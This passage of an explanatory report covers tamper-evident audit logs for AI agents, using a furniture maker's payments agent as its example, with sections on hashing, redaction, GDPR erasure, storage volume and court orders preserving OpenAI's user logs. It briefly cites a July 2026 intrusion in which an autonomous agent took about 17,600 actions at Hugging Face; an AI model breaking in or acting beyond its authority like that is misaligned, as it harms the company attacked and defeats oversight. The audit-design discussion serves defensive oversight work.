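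Storing only digests reveals even less, as long as nobody can guess the original. An amount up to €20,000, counted in cents, has only two million possible values, so a laptop could compute the digest of each one in seconds and find the match. The recorder should therefore add a long random number to the amount before computing the digest, and give that number to the customer. Someone must also keep the original.

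Redaction is less dependable. Zorz explains that halo-record redacts by looking for common patterns, so a name or an account number in an unusual format could remain in its records. Kuan's page nonetheless claims that the package keeps secrets and personal data out "by construction".

### Erasing a person from a permanent record

Under Article 17 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, people can ask a company to erase their personal data. The right has exceptions, including for data the company needs to meet a legal obligation or defend a legal claim. The furniture maker could therefore usually keep its payment records for as long as tax law required. It would have a weaker case for keeping everything a clerk had typed to the agent.

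Sharif's log format replaces an erased record with a placeholder called a tombstone. It also lets the recorder compute a digest of an action's full content before any redaction. If the operator later erases the content, anyone who lawfully kept a copy can prove that it matches the original. The format also recommends identifying a human approver by a role or a pseudonym. The furniture maker would keep the list that links pseudonyms to names, and could erase a person's entry without changing the log.

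Another method is to encrypt each record with its own key. Destroying every copy of the key then makes all encrypted copies of that record unreadable, wherever they are stored. The hash chain stays intact because the encrypted text doesn't change. None of these techniques guarantees compliance, since a digest or pseudonym may still count as personal data if someone can link it to a person.

An operator could also use a placeholder to hide a bad payment. An outside store can guard against this by examining the erasure request before replacing the record.

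### Volume, break-ins and dependence

Storing the records would be much easier than reading them. Sharif recommends a maximum of 64 kilobytes per record. Kuan told Zorz about a July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which an autonomous agent took roughly 17,600 actions over five days. At the maximum recommended size, one record for each action would fill about 1.1 gigabytes, which would fit on a phone. Zorz calculates that reading them at one action a minute would take twelve days without a break.

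Storing copies of every document and web page an agent reads would take far more space, so it makes sense to protect only the records an audit will depend on. Ghanem and Al-Bander call these "load-bearing" records. For the payments agent, they would include payment requests, bank responses, approvals, and changes to permissions or log settings. Debugging logs could stay on the platform.

The customer or its auditor should choose these categories in advance. If the operator decided record by record, it could classify the unapproved payment as unimportant. The records' scope declarations should list the excluded categories.

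A shared store of readable records would attract attackers. Customer-held stores spread that risk, although a furniture maker may protect its own machines less well than a specialist would. Witnesses largely avoid the risk because they hold only checkpoints.

If most agent platforms used the same two or three stores, moving the records could also replace dependence on one platform with dependence on a few store operators. Britain has a similar problem with auditors, where the market is concentrated enough that the FRC has joined the Bank of England and other authorities in simulating the failure of a large audit firm. An open record format, such as halo-record's, would make switching stores easier, especially if the contract guaranteed the right to do so.

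### The order to preserve OpenAI's user logs

A court can change how long a company keeps its records and who sees them, regardless of what the company has promised its users. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers, US magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve logs that it would otherwise have deleted (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang, 2025). The order followed months of argument over OpenAI's deletion of its models' output.

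According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the preservation order applied to most ChatGPT subscriptions and to developers who used OpenAI's models. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats within 30 days, but the order required it to keep them. The order didn't affect developers with a "zero data retention" agreement. OpenAI never stored their prompts or answers, so no order could have preserved them.

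OpenAI's general duty to preserve logs ended on 26 September 2025. *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025), filed on 9 October, confirmed that date and required OpenAI to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI also agreed to continue preserving the logs of accounts linked to websites the publishers had named.

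The order protected the logs from routine deletion but did not require OpenAI, the company being sued, to give anyone else a copy. OpenAI kept them in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could access.

A separate ruling in the same case did require disclosure, when District Judge Sidney Stein upheld orders in January 2026 for OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT logs. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that OpenAI had offered to search for the relevant conversations itself, but the court would not let it choose them. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the safeguards that satisfied the court on privacy: a sample of 20 million from tens of billions of logs, the removal of identifying details, and an order restricting how the parties could use the logs.

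A third-party store of readable payment records could receive a similar order in a dispute that did not involve the furniture maker. If the store held only records encrypted with the furniture maker's key, it could not hand over anything readable. The court would have to ask the furniture maker for the records, and the furniture maker could then argue its own case.
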